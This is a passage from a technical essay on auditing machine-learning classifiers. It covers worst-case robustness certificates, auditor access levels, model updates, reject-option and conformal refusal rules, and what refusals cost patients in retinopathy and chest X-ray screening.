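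Trying every setting takes a long time, so PROSAC uses Bayesian optimization to look for the largest p-value. This search may miss the worst setting, so the proof requires a stricter cut-off than 5%. How much stricter depends on how many rounds the search runs and how smoothly the p-value varies between settings, which the auditor may not know.

Feng and colleagues tested nine image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Larger models generally withstood the attacks better than smaller ones. Vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture, did better than ResNets, which rely more on local detail. PROSAC limits the chance of certifying an unsafe model but not the chance of rejecting a safe one.

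A certificate doesn't cover other attacks, larger changes or settings not on the list. Even the named attack may miss harmful changes within the budget, so PROSAC doesn't set an upper limit on the worst case for any single image. It also averages over images, so a model could pass even if the attack fools it on nearly one image in ten. Feng and colleagues give a missed melanoma no more weight than a false alarm, though they say other loss functions would work with some changes.

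Their definition of risk counts an image only if the model classified it correctly before the attack, so a classifier that got every image wrong would have zero risk and pass. This is another reason to report accuracy on the original inputs.

### What the auditor's access changes

AuditAI and the exact calculations of maximum deviation require access to the model's internals. PROSAC needs only queries if the attack it uses needs only queries, as two of the four attacks in the experiments did. But Feng and colleagues found that attacks with access to gradients did more damage, even with smaller budgets. Withstanding a query-only attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety than withstanding one that uses gradients.

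*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out which methods each level of access allows. With black-box access, an auditor can write test inputs by hand, use searches that need no gradients, or try attacks developed on another model. Some searches need the model's output probabilities, which Casper and colleagues class as grey-box access. With white-box access, she can follow gradients, alter the model's internal activity, or retrain it to see whether it has harmful abilities that ordinary tests don't reveal. "Outside-the-box" access gives her the training data, documentation and internal test results, which can help her decide where to search.

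Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. The auditor can't try every possible input, so the result depends heavily on which ones she thinks of, and she can easily miss unusual failures. She also can't test components separately. If a clinic's software screens out some photographs before they reach the classifier, for instance, she may be unable to tell whether the screening or the classifier caused a result. A developer who knows the test can also tune a model to look better on it than it really is.

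Companies worry that wider access would expose their models to theft. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own programs on a model through an interface that prevents copying, or having them work at a secure site. Legal duties of confidentiality could add protection.

Cen and Alur think every auditor should have at least query access, which they compare with other kinds of partial access. The training data or method alone can't settle how a model behaves, because the same data or method can produce many different models. Queries avoid this problem, reveal few trade secrets and are cheap enough to repeat often. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more access, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it might seem. But they think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, partly because auditors can't design a new procedure for every system.

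The access needed for a worst-case audit depends on the conclusion the auditor wants to support. Black-box access can be enough to show that a classifier is unsafe, because a failure is equally real whether the auditor finds it through queries or gradients. White-box access matters much more when a search finds nothing, because it lets the auditor search more thoroughly and may make it possible to prove an upper limit on how badly the classifier can fail.

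Cen and Alur also describe an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that a classifier complies with the rules, a search that finds nothing leaves that presumption in place, so a weak search favors the developer. In PROSAC, the starting presumption is that the model is unsafe, so a weak test can't lead to a certificate. Regulators who want reassurance from an audit should probably start from the same presumption.

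An auditor with white-box access still needs realistic data. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include little snow, although one customer drives only in a snowy region. In Srivastava's formal comparison, the white-box auditor may also sample inputs from actual use, but the black-box auditor can't. Even with a perfect method for reading the model's internal state, the formula calls for about 39,000 samples to estimate the average risk within five percentage points with 95% confidence. An auditor who could submit inputs from actual use and check the answers would need only about 740 by a standard statistical bound, without seeing inside the model. Some of the white-box auditor's advantage therefore comes from being able to sample those inputs.

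### When the developer updates the model

A proof about a classifier applies only to the version that was checked. Suppose the lender changes its formula to 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6. The applicant's score drops from 4 to 3, and she would now be rejected if her savings and income each fell by £10,000, which the earlier proof had ruled out. The new formula might still be more accurate on average.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) warns that an update can break behavior users relied on even when overall accuracy improves. It proposes that developers commit before training to a region of inputs that the update may affect, then test for changes everywhere else. This test doesn't require correct labels because it only compares the behavior of the old and new versions.

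An auditor can quickly try her old counterfactuals on the new version. If one of them still causes a missed cancer, the lower limit still holds. If none does, those failures are gone, but the update may have created others, so she has to search again.

A full audit can take months, and a company may want to change its model in the meantime. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study which changes would preserve the property under audit. They focus on statistical parity, measured by the gap between two groups' rates of favorable decisions. The auditor receives a sample of the old model's decisions and a description of the models the company might adopt, then looks for those with the same gap as the old model. They prove that the number of decisions she needs depends on how many different patterns of treatment across the two groups the possible models can produce.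 If the variety of patterns is unlimited, no finite sample is enough.

In the experiments, the company replaced a simple statistical model with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 decisions, the estimated gap was off by about 2.3 percentage points on criminal-justice records and 0.8 points on school records.

Individual decisions can change even when the gap stays the same. A lender's new model could approve as many women as the old one but choose different women, and leave many of them closer to rejection. Ajarra and Basu say their framework extends to robust risk, the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change leads to an error. Robust risk is much closer to what a worst-case audit measures, but their experiments tested only statistical parity.

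A developer can also restrict the update in advance. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a region around the model's current weights within which every model meets a stated performance requirement. If training moves the weights outside the region, the program moves them back to a nearby point inside it. The developer then doesn't have to recheck that requirement, whatever data or training method produced the update. Finding the largest such region is impractical, so the paper uses simple shapes such as boxes, which may exclude some safe updates. Its experiments used average accuracy on an earlier task as the requirement, so an update that satisfied it could still make the worst case worse.

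An auditor can use maximum deviation to carry a worst-case result over from an old version of a model to a new one. Suppose the auditor has proved that a loan model gives an applicant a score of at least 0.70 under every allowed change, and the threshold for approval is 0.50. If the two versions' scores never differ by more than 0.15 within that set of changes, the new score stays at 0.55 or above and approval is still certain. If the scores can differ by 0.30, the new version might reject the applicant, and the auditor would have to examine it directly. Wei and colleagues suggest a similar use for medical devices, where the US Food and Drug Administration may accept evidence that an updated model is substantially equivalent to an approved one.

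## Turning audit findings into rules for refusing inputs

Suppose an auditor has confirmed 40 counterfactuals in which a small edit made the classifier miss a melanoma it had correctly identified. The developer has retrained the classifier, but some of the failures remain, so the clinic wants the system to refuse photographs like these and pass them to a dermatologist. The rule can't just list the 40 edited pictures, because no patient's photograph will match one exactly.

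### From counterfactuals to a condition

The auditor first groups the failures by what the edits changed. If 25 of the 40 darkened the photograph, 9 blurred it and 6 had nothing obvious in common, she has two candidate conditions, darkness and blur. A condition can't depend on the diagnosis, so "low average brightness" would work but "dark photographs of melanomas" wouldn't.

She then confirms the condition on real photographs, because the edits may have changed more than the brightness. She collects dark photographs with biopsy results and measures how often the classifier gets them right.

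She also needs to know how common dark photographs are. She can't estimate this from the 25 darkened pictures, because a worst-case search doesn't account for likelihood. The clinic in the earlier example had 12 sufficiently dark photographs among its last 4,000. At that rate, it would need almost 17,000 photographs to collect 50 dark ones. Staff could collect them faster by photographing the same moles again in a dim room, which would help estimate the classifier's accuracy but not how often dark photographs occur.

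After she has chosen a rule and its limits, she tests it on photographs she did not use to make either choice. If she had tried 20 conditions that make no difference, and each had a 5% chance of looking harmful by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

She can choose from four kinds of rule, or combine them:

| Rule | What the system refuses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input condition | Photographs below a set brightness | Misses failures that nobody has described |
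| Confidence threshold | Photographs on which the classifier reports low confidence | Misses confident mistakes |
| Stability rule | Photographs whose label changes after a small edit | Misses mistakes that small edits don't change |
| Withdrawal | Every photograph in a particular use | Loses the correct answers too |

### Chow's threshold

C. K. Chow worked out the best confidence threshold in papers from 1957 and 1970. Suppose an error costs 10, a refusal costs 2 and a correct answer costs nothing. If the classifier's answer has a probability p of being correct, answering costs 10(1 − p) on average. Refusing is cheaper when

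10(1 − p) > 2, which means p < 0.8

The system should therefore refuse whenever its confidence is below 80%. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the threshold is 1 minus the loss from a refusal, where an error has a loss of 1. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so refusing is never worthwhile if its loss is more than half that of an error.

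The rule changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a missed cancer, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a refusal. If the probability of melanoma is q, the average penalty is 10q for an all-clear and 1 − q for a melanoma call. The system should refuse when both averages are above 0.5, which happens when q is between 5% and 50%. It would refuse a photograph with a 94% chance of being harmless but answer "melanoma" on one with a 51% chance of being a melanoma. If the penalty for a refusal were 2, the system should never refuse, because the better of the two answers has an average penalty of at most about 0.91.

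Confidence thresholds often work well on ordinary test data. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 result by Geifman and El-Yaniv, whose system reduced its error rate on ImageNet to 2% by classifying only 60% of the images. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the system's five best guesses.

### What the audit adds

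Chow's calculation assumes that the classifier's confidence is accurate. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 photographs are dark, and the classifier reports 95% confidence on these but gets only 60% right. With the 80% threshold, it answers all 50. At a loss of 10 per wrong answer, the expected loss is 50 × 0.4 × 10 = 200. Refusing them, at a loss of 2 each, gives 50 × 2 = 100, so a rule against dark photographs reduces the expected loss by 100. In the clinic where only 3 photographs in 1,000 are dark, the same rule reduces it by 6.

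Refusing dark photographs is worthwhile if the classifier's accuracy on them is below 80%, but a small sample may not show whether it is. If the classifier gets 30 of 50 dark photographs right, its true accuracy is probably between 45% and 74%, so refusing them makes sense. If it gets 6 of 10 right, the range is 26% to 88%, which includes 80%, so the auditor needs more photographs.

An ordinary check on the classifier's confidence could miss the problem. Suppose the classifier also reports 95% confidence on the other 950 photographs and gets 97% of them right. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is then just over 95%, which almost exactly matches its confidence.

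The rule reduces coverage, the share of photographs that the system answers, from 100% to 95%. It also reduces selective risk, the error rate on the answered photographs, from 4.85% to 3%. Refusing 50 photographs at random would have left selective risk at about 4.85%, while a perfect rule that refused the mistakes first would have reduced it to zero.

Adjusting the confidence scores wouldn't have the same effect. If the developer lowered every 95% to 90%, the dark photographs would still have the same score as the rest. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains that, for a given coverage, only the ranking of the scores determines which inputs are refused, so an adjustment that preserves the ranking leaves selective risk unchanged. In an experiment with small photographs from 100 classes, a standard adjustment made the confidence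 scores much more accurate but hardly brought selective risk closer to that of a perfect ranking. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks helped more, because it changed the ranking. A condition from an audit also changes the ranking, by moving the dark photographs to the bottom.

### Refusing unstable inputs

A stability rule refuses an input if a small change would alter its label. For a linear classifier, this can be the same as a confidence threshold. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) describes the usual method for such models as refusing any input whose score falls between two limits. The lender that uses 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 could refuse to decide automatically on applicants who score between −1 and 1. An applicant's distance to the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by 5, so these are exactly the applicants within 0.2 of the boundary.

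The two rules can differ when the boundary bends. For the lender that ignores savings above £20,000, an applicant with £40,000 in savings and an income of £20,000 has a score of 2 and is 0.5 from the boundary. Someone with £12,000 in savings and an income of £26,000 also has a score of 2 but is 0.4 from the boundary. A stability rule with a limit of 0.45 would refuse to decide on the second applicant but not the first, while any limit on the score would treat them the same.

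Refusing inputs near the boundary catches ambiguous cases but not necessarily unusual ones. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call these two kinds of refusal ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. An input can be a long way from the boundary simply because it is a long way from everything the classifier has learned. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, describe a score that deals with both. Their classifiers store a few typical examples, called prototypes, for each class and give a new input the label of the nearest one. The score is

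(d₋ − d₊) / (d₋ + d₊)

where d₊ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype and d₋ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If the distances are 1 and 4, the score is 0.6. If they are 2 and 2.5, the input is nearly as close to another class, and the score drops to 0.11. If they are 100 and 110, the input is far from both prototypes, and the score is 0.05. A rule that refuses low scores would catch both of the last two inputs.

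For a neural network, the rule depends on a search that may miss a small change that alters the label. A stable answer can also be wrong. If a photograph is so dark that the mole is barely visible, the classifier may give an all-clear that no small edit changes. The auditor should therefore compare the error rates on unstable and stable photographs before adopting the rule. If the rates are similar, the rule would turn patients away for little benefit.

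### Withdrawing an output or a use

Sometimes nobody can describe the condition that causes a failure. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) describes an online photo service that labelled a picture of a Black person as a gorilla. The service stopped using that label for any photograph, including those of gorillas.

Weiss and Tonella consider this a drastic workaround. They prefer a supervisor, a program that monitors the classifier's uncertainty and switches to a safe alternative when it gets too high. A self-driving car could stop at the side of the road, and the photo service could ask a person to label the picture. But a supervisor would have prevented the insult only if the classifier had been uncertain about that picture. When a mistake is this offensive and the developer can't predict when it will happen, removing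 the label seems reasonable, at least until there is a better option.

Chow's costs make it harder to justify withdrawing a classifier from a whole use. Refusing all 1,000 photographs has a total cost of 2,000, which is justified only if the classifier gets more than 200 of them wrong and no narrower rule would avoid enough of the errors. A clinic could instead withdraw it from one part of its work, such as classifying photographs that patients take at home. The law may also forbid a use regardless of the average cost.

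### A refusal rule built from an audit

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana et al., 2025) comes closest to testing a refusal rule built from a worst-case search. Its system, IFAC, refuses predictions that seem unfair or uncertain. It looks for patterns in the classifier's predictions instead of searching for small harmful changes.

Lenders and colleagues used 40% of their data to train a classifier, 15% to find unfair patterns, 15% to set the refusal thresholds and 30% for testing. In one experiment, the classifier predicted whether people had high or low incomes. One unfair pattern was that it predicted low incomes more often for Black women in their thirties who worked in management than for other people of the same age and occupation.

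When someone belongs to a group like this, IFAC runs a second check by finding the 10 most similar white men in the training data and the 10 most similar people from all other groups. If the share with high incomes is more than 30 percentage points higher among the white men, IFAC treats a "low income" prediction as unfair. This resembles a counterfactual test of race and sex, but it compares the person with real people, so it can't produce an impossible person.

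The researchers set a target coverage of 80% and compared IFAC with a plain confidence threshold. For one type of classifier, a random forest, the threshold raised accuracy on the answered cases from 78% to 83%. But it made the classifier less likely to overlook high earners who were white men and more likely to overlook those in other groups. The largest gap in this error rate, between white men and Black women, grew to 40 percentage points. IFAC raised accuracy only to 80% but reduced the largest gap to about 20 points. On records of criminal defendants, the two methods were equally accurate, and IFAC again narrowed the gaps while the threshold widened them.

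IFAC also shows the reviewer why it refused a prediction. In two examples from Lenders and colleagues, it refused a "low income" prediction for a Black woman because most of the similar white men had high incomes. In the first, many of those men had more education and worked longer hours than she did, so a reviewer might keep the prediction. In the second, the men matched her in education and hours, so a reviewer might overrule the prediction.

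No reviewers took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether the people whose cases IFAC refused would have got better decisions. IFAC can also reverse a prediction that seems both unfair and uncertain. A clinic shouldn't use that feature, because doubt about a benign prediction doesn't establish that the mole is a melanoma.

### Guarantees from calibration data

A rule that does well on one set of photographs may do worse on the next. To allow for this, the auditor can set the rule with calibration data (labelled examples that the developer didn't use for training) and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. Even if the classifier made no mistakes, she would need 59 photographs to be 95% confident that its error rate was below 5%.

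*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used this approach to compare several refusal scores. The classifier sorted small photographs into ten classes and was right 92.9% of the time. One score was entropy, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. Another was feature distance, which measures how far the network's internal representation of an image is from the average for the predicted class. A third combined both with the classifier's confidence.

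For each threshold, Gogulapati counted the errors among the calibration images that the rule would answer and calculated an upper limit on the error rate. The study considered 315 rules in total, so the limits had to be strict enough for all of them to hold together with 95% confidence. For each score, Gogulapati then chose the rule that answered the most calibration images with an upper limit of no more than 5%. The table gives the share of 10,000 test images that each chosen rule answered:

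| Score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Feature distance | No rule qualified | No rule qualified | 62.0% |
| Entropy, confidence and distance | No rule qualified | 67.7% | 80.6% |

The classifier's confidence alone did almost exactly as well as entropy. Adding feature distance made the rule worse, particularly on the images ranked most trustworthy. The top 5,000 included 8 errors when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by the combined score.

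With 1,000 calibration images, the entropy rule had a target of 5%, an upper limit of 4.03% and an error rate of 2.05% on the test images. An auditor should report all three figures, because a clinic that saw only the test error rate might mistake it for the guarantee.

Gogulapati trained the classifier only once, tested a fairly simple measure of distance, and used no dark, blurred or otherwise disturbed images, so the study doesn't rule out using distance to detect unfamiliar inputs. But it does give good reason to compare any new refusal rule with plain confidence at the same coverage. It also matters that Gogulapati fixed the 315 rules before looking at the calibration labels. An auditor who tries 40 conditions on the calibration data and keeps the best one has to correct for having tried all 40.

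Conformal prediction is another way to get a guarantee. For each possible label, the method measures how strange a new photograph would be with that label. It then calculates a p-value, roughly the share of calibration photographs that are at least as strange, and keeps every label whose p-value is above a chosen level ε. If ε is 5%, the correct label is among those kept about 95% of the time.

With two classes, the method can keep one label, both or neither. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues turn this into a refusal rule by answering only when exactly one label remains. If both remain, the photograph is ambiguous. If neither does, it is unlike anything in the calibration data. They show that the error rate on the answered photographs is

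(ε − P(neither)) / P(exactly one)

Suppose ε is 5% and, out of 1,000 photographs, the method keeps neither label for 10, both labels for 490 and exactly one for 500. It should make about 50 errors. The 10 photographs with no label count as errors, and those with both labels can't be errors, so the other 40 or so must be among the 500 that the system answers. The error rate on those is about 8%, which might surprise a clinic that chose 5%. If the calibration set is fixed, as it usually would be in a clinic, the formula needs an adjustment that earlier papers left out.

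An overall error level of 5% can hide a much higher error rate on dark photographs. A variant called Mondrian conformal prediction avoids this by calibrating each category separately, so the auditor could make dark photographs their own category. But with only 12 dark calibration photographs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/13, or 7.7%. The method could then never exclude a label at the 5% level, so it would refuse every dark photograph. She would need at least 19 dark calibration photographs for the method to answer on any dark input.

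Selective risk means little without coverage, so *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) sets limits on three quantities together: selective risk, coverage, and usefulness after a penalty for refusals. If each answer adds 1 and each refusal subtracts 2, a system with 95% coverage has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 per photograph. At 60% coverage, its usefulness is −0.20, even if every answer is correct.

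The method splits the data into three parts. The developer uses one to train the system, another to list possible thresholds, and the last, only once, to calculate the limits. If no threshold meets the requirements, the program reports that the task is infeasible. On one collection of photographs, the method could certify coverage 22 percentage points higher than a standard method could, but on another, a simpler method did better.

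### When new inputs differ from the calibration data

All these guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the calibration data. Conformal prediction requires the calibration and future examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. They stop being exchangeable when a clinic buys a new camera or starts treating different patients.

Rabanser and Papernot tested confidence-based refusals on artificially corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The gap between the classifier's selective risk and that of a perfect ranking widened as the corruption got worse, because the classifier became more confident about its mistakes. The gap also widened on the images from the new hospital. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied refusals when the inputs change but the possible labels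 stay the same, which is the clinic's situation. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* warns that a threshold can smoothly trade coverage for accuracy but still fail to respond properly when a video loses the evidence needed to answer a question.

An input condition can help keep the guarantee valid. If the system refuses photographs darker than nearly all those in the calibration data, the ones it answers will be more like the ones the auditor used to set the limits. The auditor should apply the condition before she calculates the limits, so that they describe the photographs the system will answer. A condition on darkness doesn't protect the clinic against other changes, such as a new camera that might alter the colors without making the photographs darker.

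### Refusals under attack

An attacker can also choose inputs that the calibration data don't represent. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, July 2026) tested whether classifiers trained to resist such attacks also refuse when they should. It compared six existing training methods on small photographs. The attacks could change each brightness value by up to 8 steps on the 255-step scale.

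Classifiers that were more accurate under attack weren't reliably better at refusing the inputs they got wrong. One newer method had an average accuracy of 69.9% on ordinary and attacked images, compared with 68.1% for basic adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images. But the newer method's score for errors that get past the refusal rule was slightly worse (8.00 versus 7.85, where lower is better).

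The researchers also measured what share of attacked images each system could answer while keeping its error rate on them to 5%. For three of the strongest methods, the figures were 26%, 23% and 18%. Answering more of the images would let many more errors through, because the classifier was often confident when an attack had fooled it.

Sournac and colleagues propose a training method that limits how far an attack can move both the answer and the confidence. It raised average accuracy to 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the existing method with the best balance, and improved the score for missed errors from 7.68 to 6.52. They also show when an attack can't change whether the classifier refuses an input. If no allowed change can move the uncertainty score by more than 0.1, an input whose score is 0.2 below the refusal limit will always get an answer, though that answer could still be wrong.

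The standard attacks in these tests try only to change the label. An attacker who also tried to keep the confidence high might get more errors past the refusal rule. An auditor can look for such errors by repeating the search on the whole system, with a harm of 10 for an error and 2 for a refusal. Searching for errors alone would miss small changes that make the system refuse an input it would otherwise have answered correctly.

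### Explaining a refusal

Counterfactuals can also explain why a system refused an input. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, who found no earlier work on this, look for the smallest change that would have got an answer:

minimize the sum of the changes, subject to r(x′) ≥ θ

The system refuses an input when the certainty score r is below the limit θ. For a dark photograph, a counterfactual might show that the system would have answered if the picture had been 10% brighter, so the nurse could turn on a light and try again. For a cancer test, it might highlight an unusual combination of blood values.

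In a second 2022 paper, *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, Artelt, Visser and Hammer extend this to any classifier and any refusal rule. Their method tries many inputs close to the refused one and records which of them the system also refuses. It then fits a small decision tree to the results and finds a counterfactual for the tree. To test it, they added random noise to 30% of the features in four medical and chemical datasets and explained the refusals that the noise caused. Depending on the dataset and the classifier, the counterfactuals included between 4% and 50% of the disturbed features on average. Lists of the features that mattered most to the tree included more of them, between 18% and 58%.

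A counterfactual can leave out some causes of a refusal. If brightening a dark, blurred photograph is enough to get an answer, the explanation won't mention the blur. That is fine for a nurse who wants to retake the picture, but an auditor looking for every cause of refusals should use more than one method. *Even if* (2022) proposes explanations that describe a change that would not have helped. For example, a nurse might learn that the system would have refused the photograph even if it had been twice as bright.

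The clinic should also keep a private record of the answers the classifier would have given for the photographs it refused. Once a dermatologist has diagnosed those patients, the auditor can check whether the classifier's accuracy on dark photographs is still below 80%. If an update has raised it to 90%, refusing a photograph carries a loss of 2 while answering carries an expected loss of 1, so the clinic should drop the rule. Without the record, the auditor has to estimate the missing answers from other data. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) treats this as a missing-data problem, and uses "counterfactual" to mean how a classifier would have scored if it hadn't been allowed to refuse.

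## What refusals cost and who bears them

When the clinic's system refuses a dark photograph, the patient still needs a diagnosis. A dermatologist may examine the mole, a nurse may take another photograph, or the patient may get an appointment in another town and never go. The system's error rate on the photographs it classifies is the same in each case, so the clinic can't judge a refusal rule without finding out what happened to the patients whose photographs were refused.

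In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) tested IDx-DR on 1,716 people with diabetes at a German hospital. The program checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. An eye doctor also examined every patient, including those the program refused.

IDx-DR refused 438 patients because of poor image quality, and another 133 didn't have the photographs it needed. Among the 1,145 patients who got a result, it detected 90% of those with moderate or severe disease. Among all 1,716, it detected 53%. These percentages imply that 183 of the patients with a result had moderate or severe disease, and so did 130 of the 571 without one. The number of cases the hospital would miss depends on what happens to the 571:

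| Patients without a result | Missed cases, out of 313 | Eye exams |
|---|---|---|
| All have an exam | 18 | 900 |
| Half have an exam | About 83 | About 615 |
| None has an exam | 148 | 329 |

The table assumes that every patient the program flags has an exam. The program makes the same errors in every row.

A second program, RetCAD, gives a severity score even for photographs it flags as too poor to use. With RetCAD's usual threshold, the hospital would need only 369 exams but would miss 13 severe cases. Poschkamp and colleagues lowered the threshold, which raised the exams to 766 and cut the missed severe cases to 2. IDx-DR would also miss 2, but with 900 exams. A cautious threshold may therefore catch severe disease with fewer exams than a high refusal rate. However, Poschkamp and colleagues chose the threshold using the same patients they tested it on, so it may do worse on new ones.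 RetCAD's maker also provided its analyses free of charge.

In this study, 23% of the patients without a result had moderate or severe disease, compared with 16% of those with one. Other programs have found a smaller difference. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* (2018), which covers an American program without AI, sight-threatening disease wasn't substantially more common among a sample of patients with unusable photographs. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (2012) followed 3,567 patients with unusable photographs to their next screening. About 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had some, and 28% had unusable photographs again. Most patients without a result probably don't need treatment, but a clinic can't assume any one of them is healthy.

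### Google's system in Thailand

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used Google's program for detecting diabetic retinopathy. Before the clinics had the program, nurses sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere and waited up to 10 weeks for an answer. The program could in principle give one in less than 10 minutes.

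*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Google's eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had designed it to refuse poor photographs to protect its accuracy, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted. Editing is a particular worry for an auditor because a brightened photograph might pass the quality check and still mislead the classifier.

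In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), the lead researcher says the team responded by having eye specialists review unusable images alongside patients' medical records to see whether the trip was necessary, instead of automatically referring everyone. The program could still reject the same photographs, but fewer patients missed a day's work because of it.

Specialists' time is limited too. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and aimed to screen 60% of those people every year. If a fifth of the people screened had unusable images, each specialist would have about 2,700 extra cases a year. That is far fewer than if the specialists read every photograph themselves, but an appointment takes longer than reading one.

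### What later deployments show

A later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), tested a deep-learning system on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system detected 91% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked every image as a precaution. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons including disease, poor eyesight and unusable images. The study excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed, so its results leave out some of the hardest patients to screen.

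Google's system has also screened more than 600,000 people in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 4,537. Staff could take up to three photographs of each eye, and if none was usable they widened the pupils with drops and tried again. Even so, the system rejected 20.9% of the sampled images, while specialists considered only 13.1% unusable. It rejected images from 32.5% of people over 60, compared with 14.9% of younger people.

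The clinics referred everyone whose image the system rejected. They also referred all 146 patients in whom the specialists saw severe disease, so the study reports no missed severe cases. That result can't cover the 596 patients whose photographs the specialists couldn't read either.

Refusal rates vary widely between deployments. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review, found rates of 3% to 24% in several studies. In another study, the program rejected 36% of images, while an ophthalmologist rejected only 16%.

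Many referred patients never see a specialist. In a Rwandan trial described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, 51.5% of referred patients attended if they got the program's result immediately, compared with 39.6% if they had to wait for a human grader's advice. An American study in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* found that 35.5% followed up within three months when the clinic used AI and 12% when it didn't. Immediate results seem to improve attendance, but someone who hears only that the photograph was unusable may have less reason to go. Neither set of figures separates refused patients from those with signs of disease.

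### Refusals on chest X-rays

A system can refuse many cases without getting better at the rest. In *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs (effusion), fluid in the lungs (edema) and parts of the lung filled with something other than air (consolidation). Under their main rule, the classifier refuses to make a prediction when its entropy is high, meaning the probability is close to 50%.

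The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) before and after refusals, with the share refused in brackets. AUC, given here as a percentage, is the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.

| Condition | PadChest | NIH ChestX-ray14 | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 77.2 to 78.1 (16%) | 68.7 to 70.9 (25%) | 82.7 to 83.2 (3%) |
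| Effusion | 89.0 to 88.6 (36%) | 80.9 to 78.6 (46%) | 90.7 to 91.1 (3%) |
| Edema | 75.6 to 78.8 (15%) | 69.1 to 67.9 (29%) | 75.2 to 75.4 (1%) |
| Consolidation | 80.7 to 80.9 (25%) | 73.3 to 68.0 (43%) | 82.9 to 83.0 (2%) |

AUC rose in eight of the twelve cases, but most of the gains were under one point. It fell in the three NIH cases with the highest refusal rates and in the PadChest case with the highest rate. For consolidation in the NIH images, the system refused to classify 43% of patients and ranked the rest less well than it had ranked everyone. Aperstein and colleagues attribute the NIH results to differences between that collection and the others.

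The results were more favorable on F1, a measure that falls if the classifier misses sick patients or raises false alarms. F1 rose in ten of the twelve cases, including all four in the NIH images, but for NIH consolidation it rose only from 0.14 to 0.15.

The summary also overstates the benefit of refusals. It gives an average AUC of 0.79 without them and 0.83 with the entropy rule, but the four results listed for that rule average about 0.80. The study doesn't report how many of the refused patients were ill or whether radiologists diagnosed them correctly, so it can't show whether refusals would leave patients better off.

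### How refusals can widen gaps between groups

Suppose 1,000 patients have fluid around their lungs, and 800 of them already have a chest tube to drain it. The classifier has learned to look for the tube, so it does badly on the 200 patients without one. It then refuses the cases on which it is least confident:

| | With a tube | Without a tube | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
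| Correct before refusals | 720 (90%) | 80 (40%) | 800 (80%) |
| Answered | 640 | 100 | 740 |
| Correct among those answered | 620 (97%) | 30 (30%) | 650 (88%) |

Average accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, but accuracy for patients without a tube falls from 40% to 30%. The classifier often labels these patients healthy with high confidence because it detects no tube, so the rule keeps many of those mistakes and refuses many correct answers.

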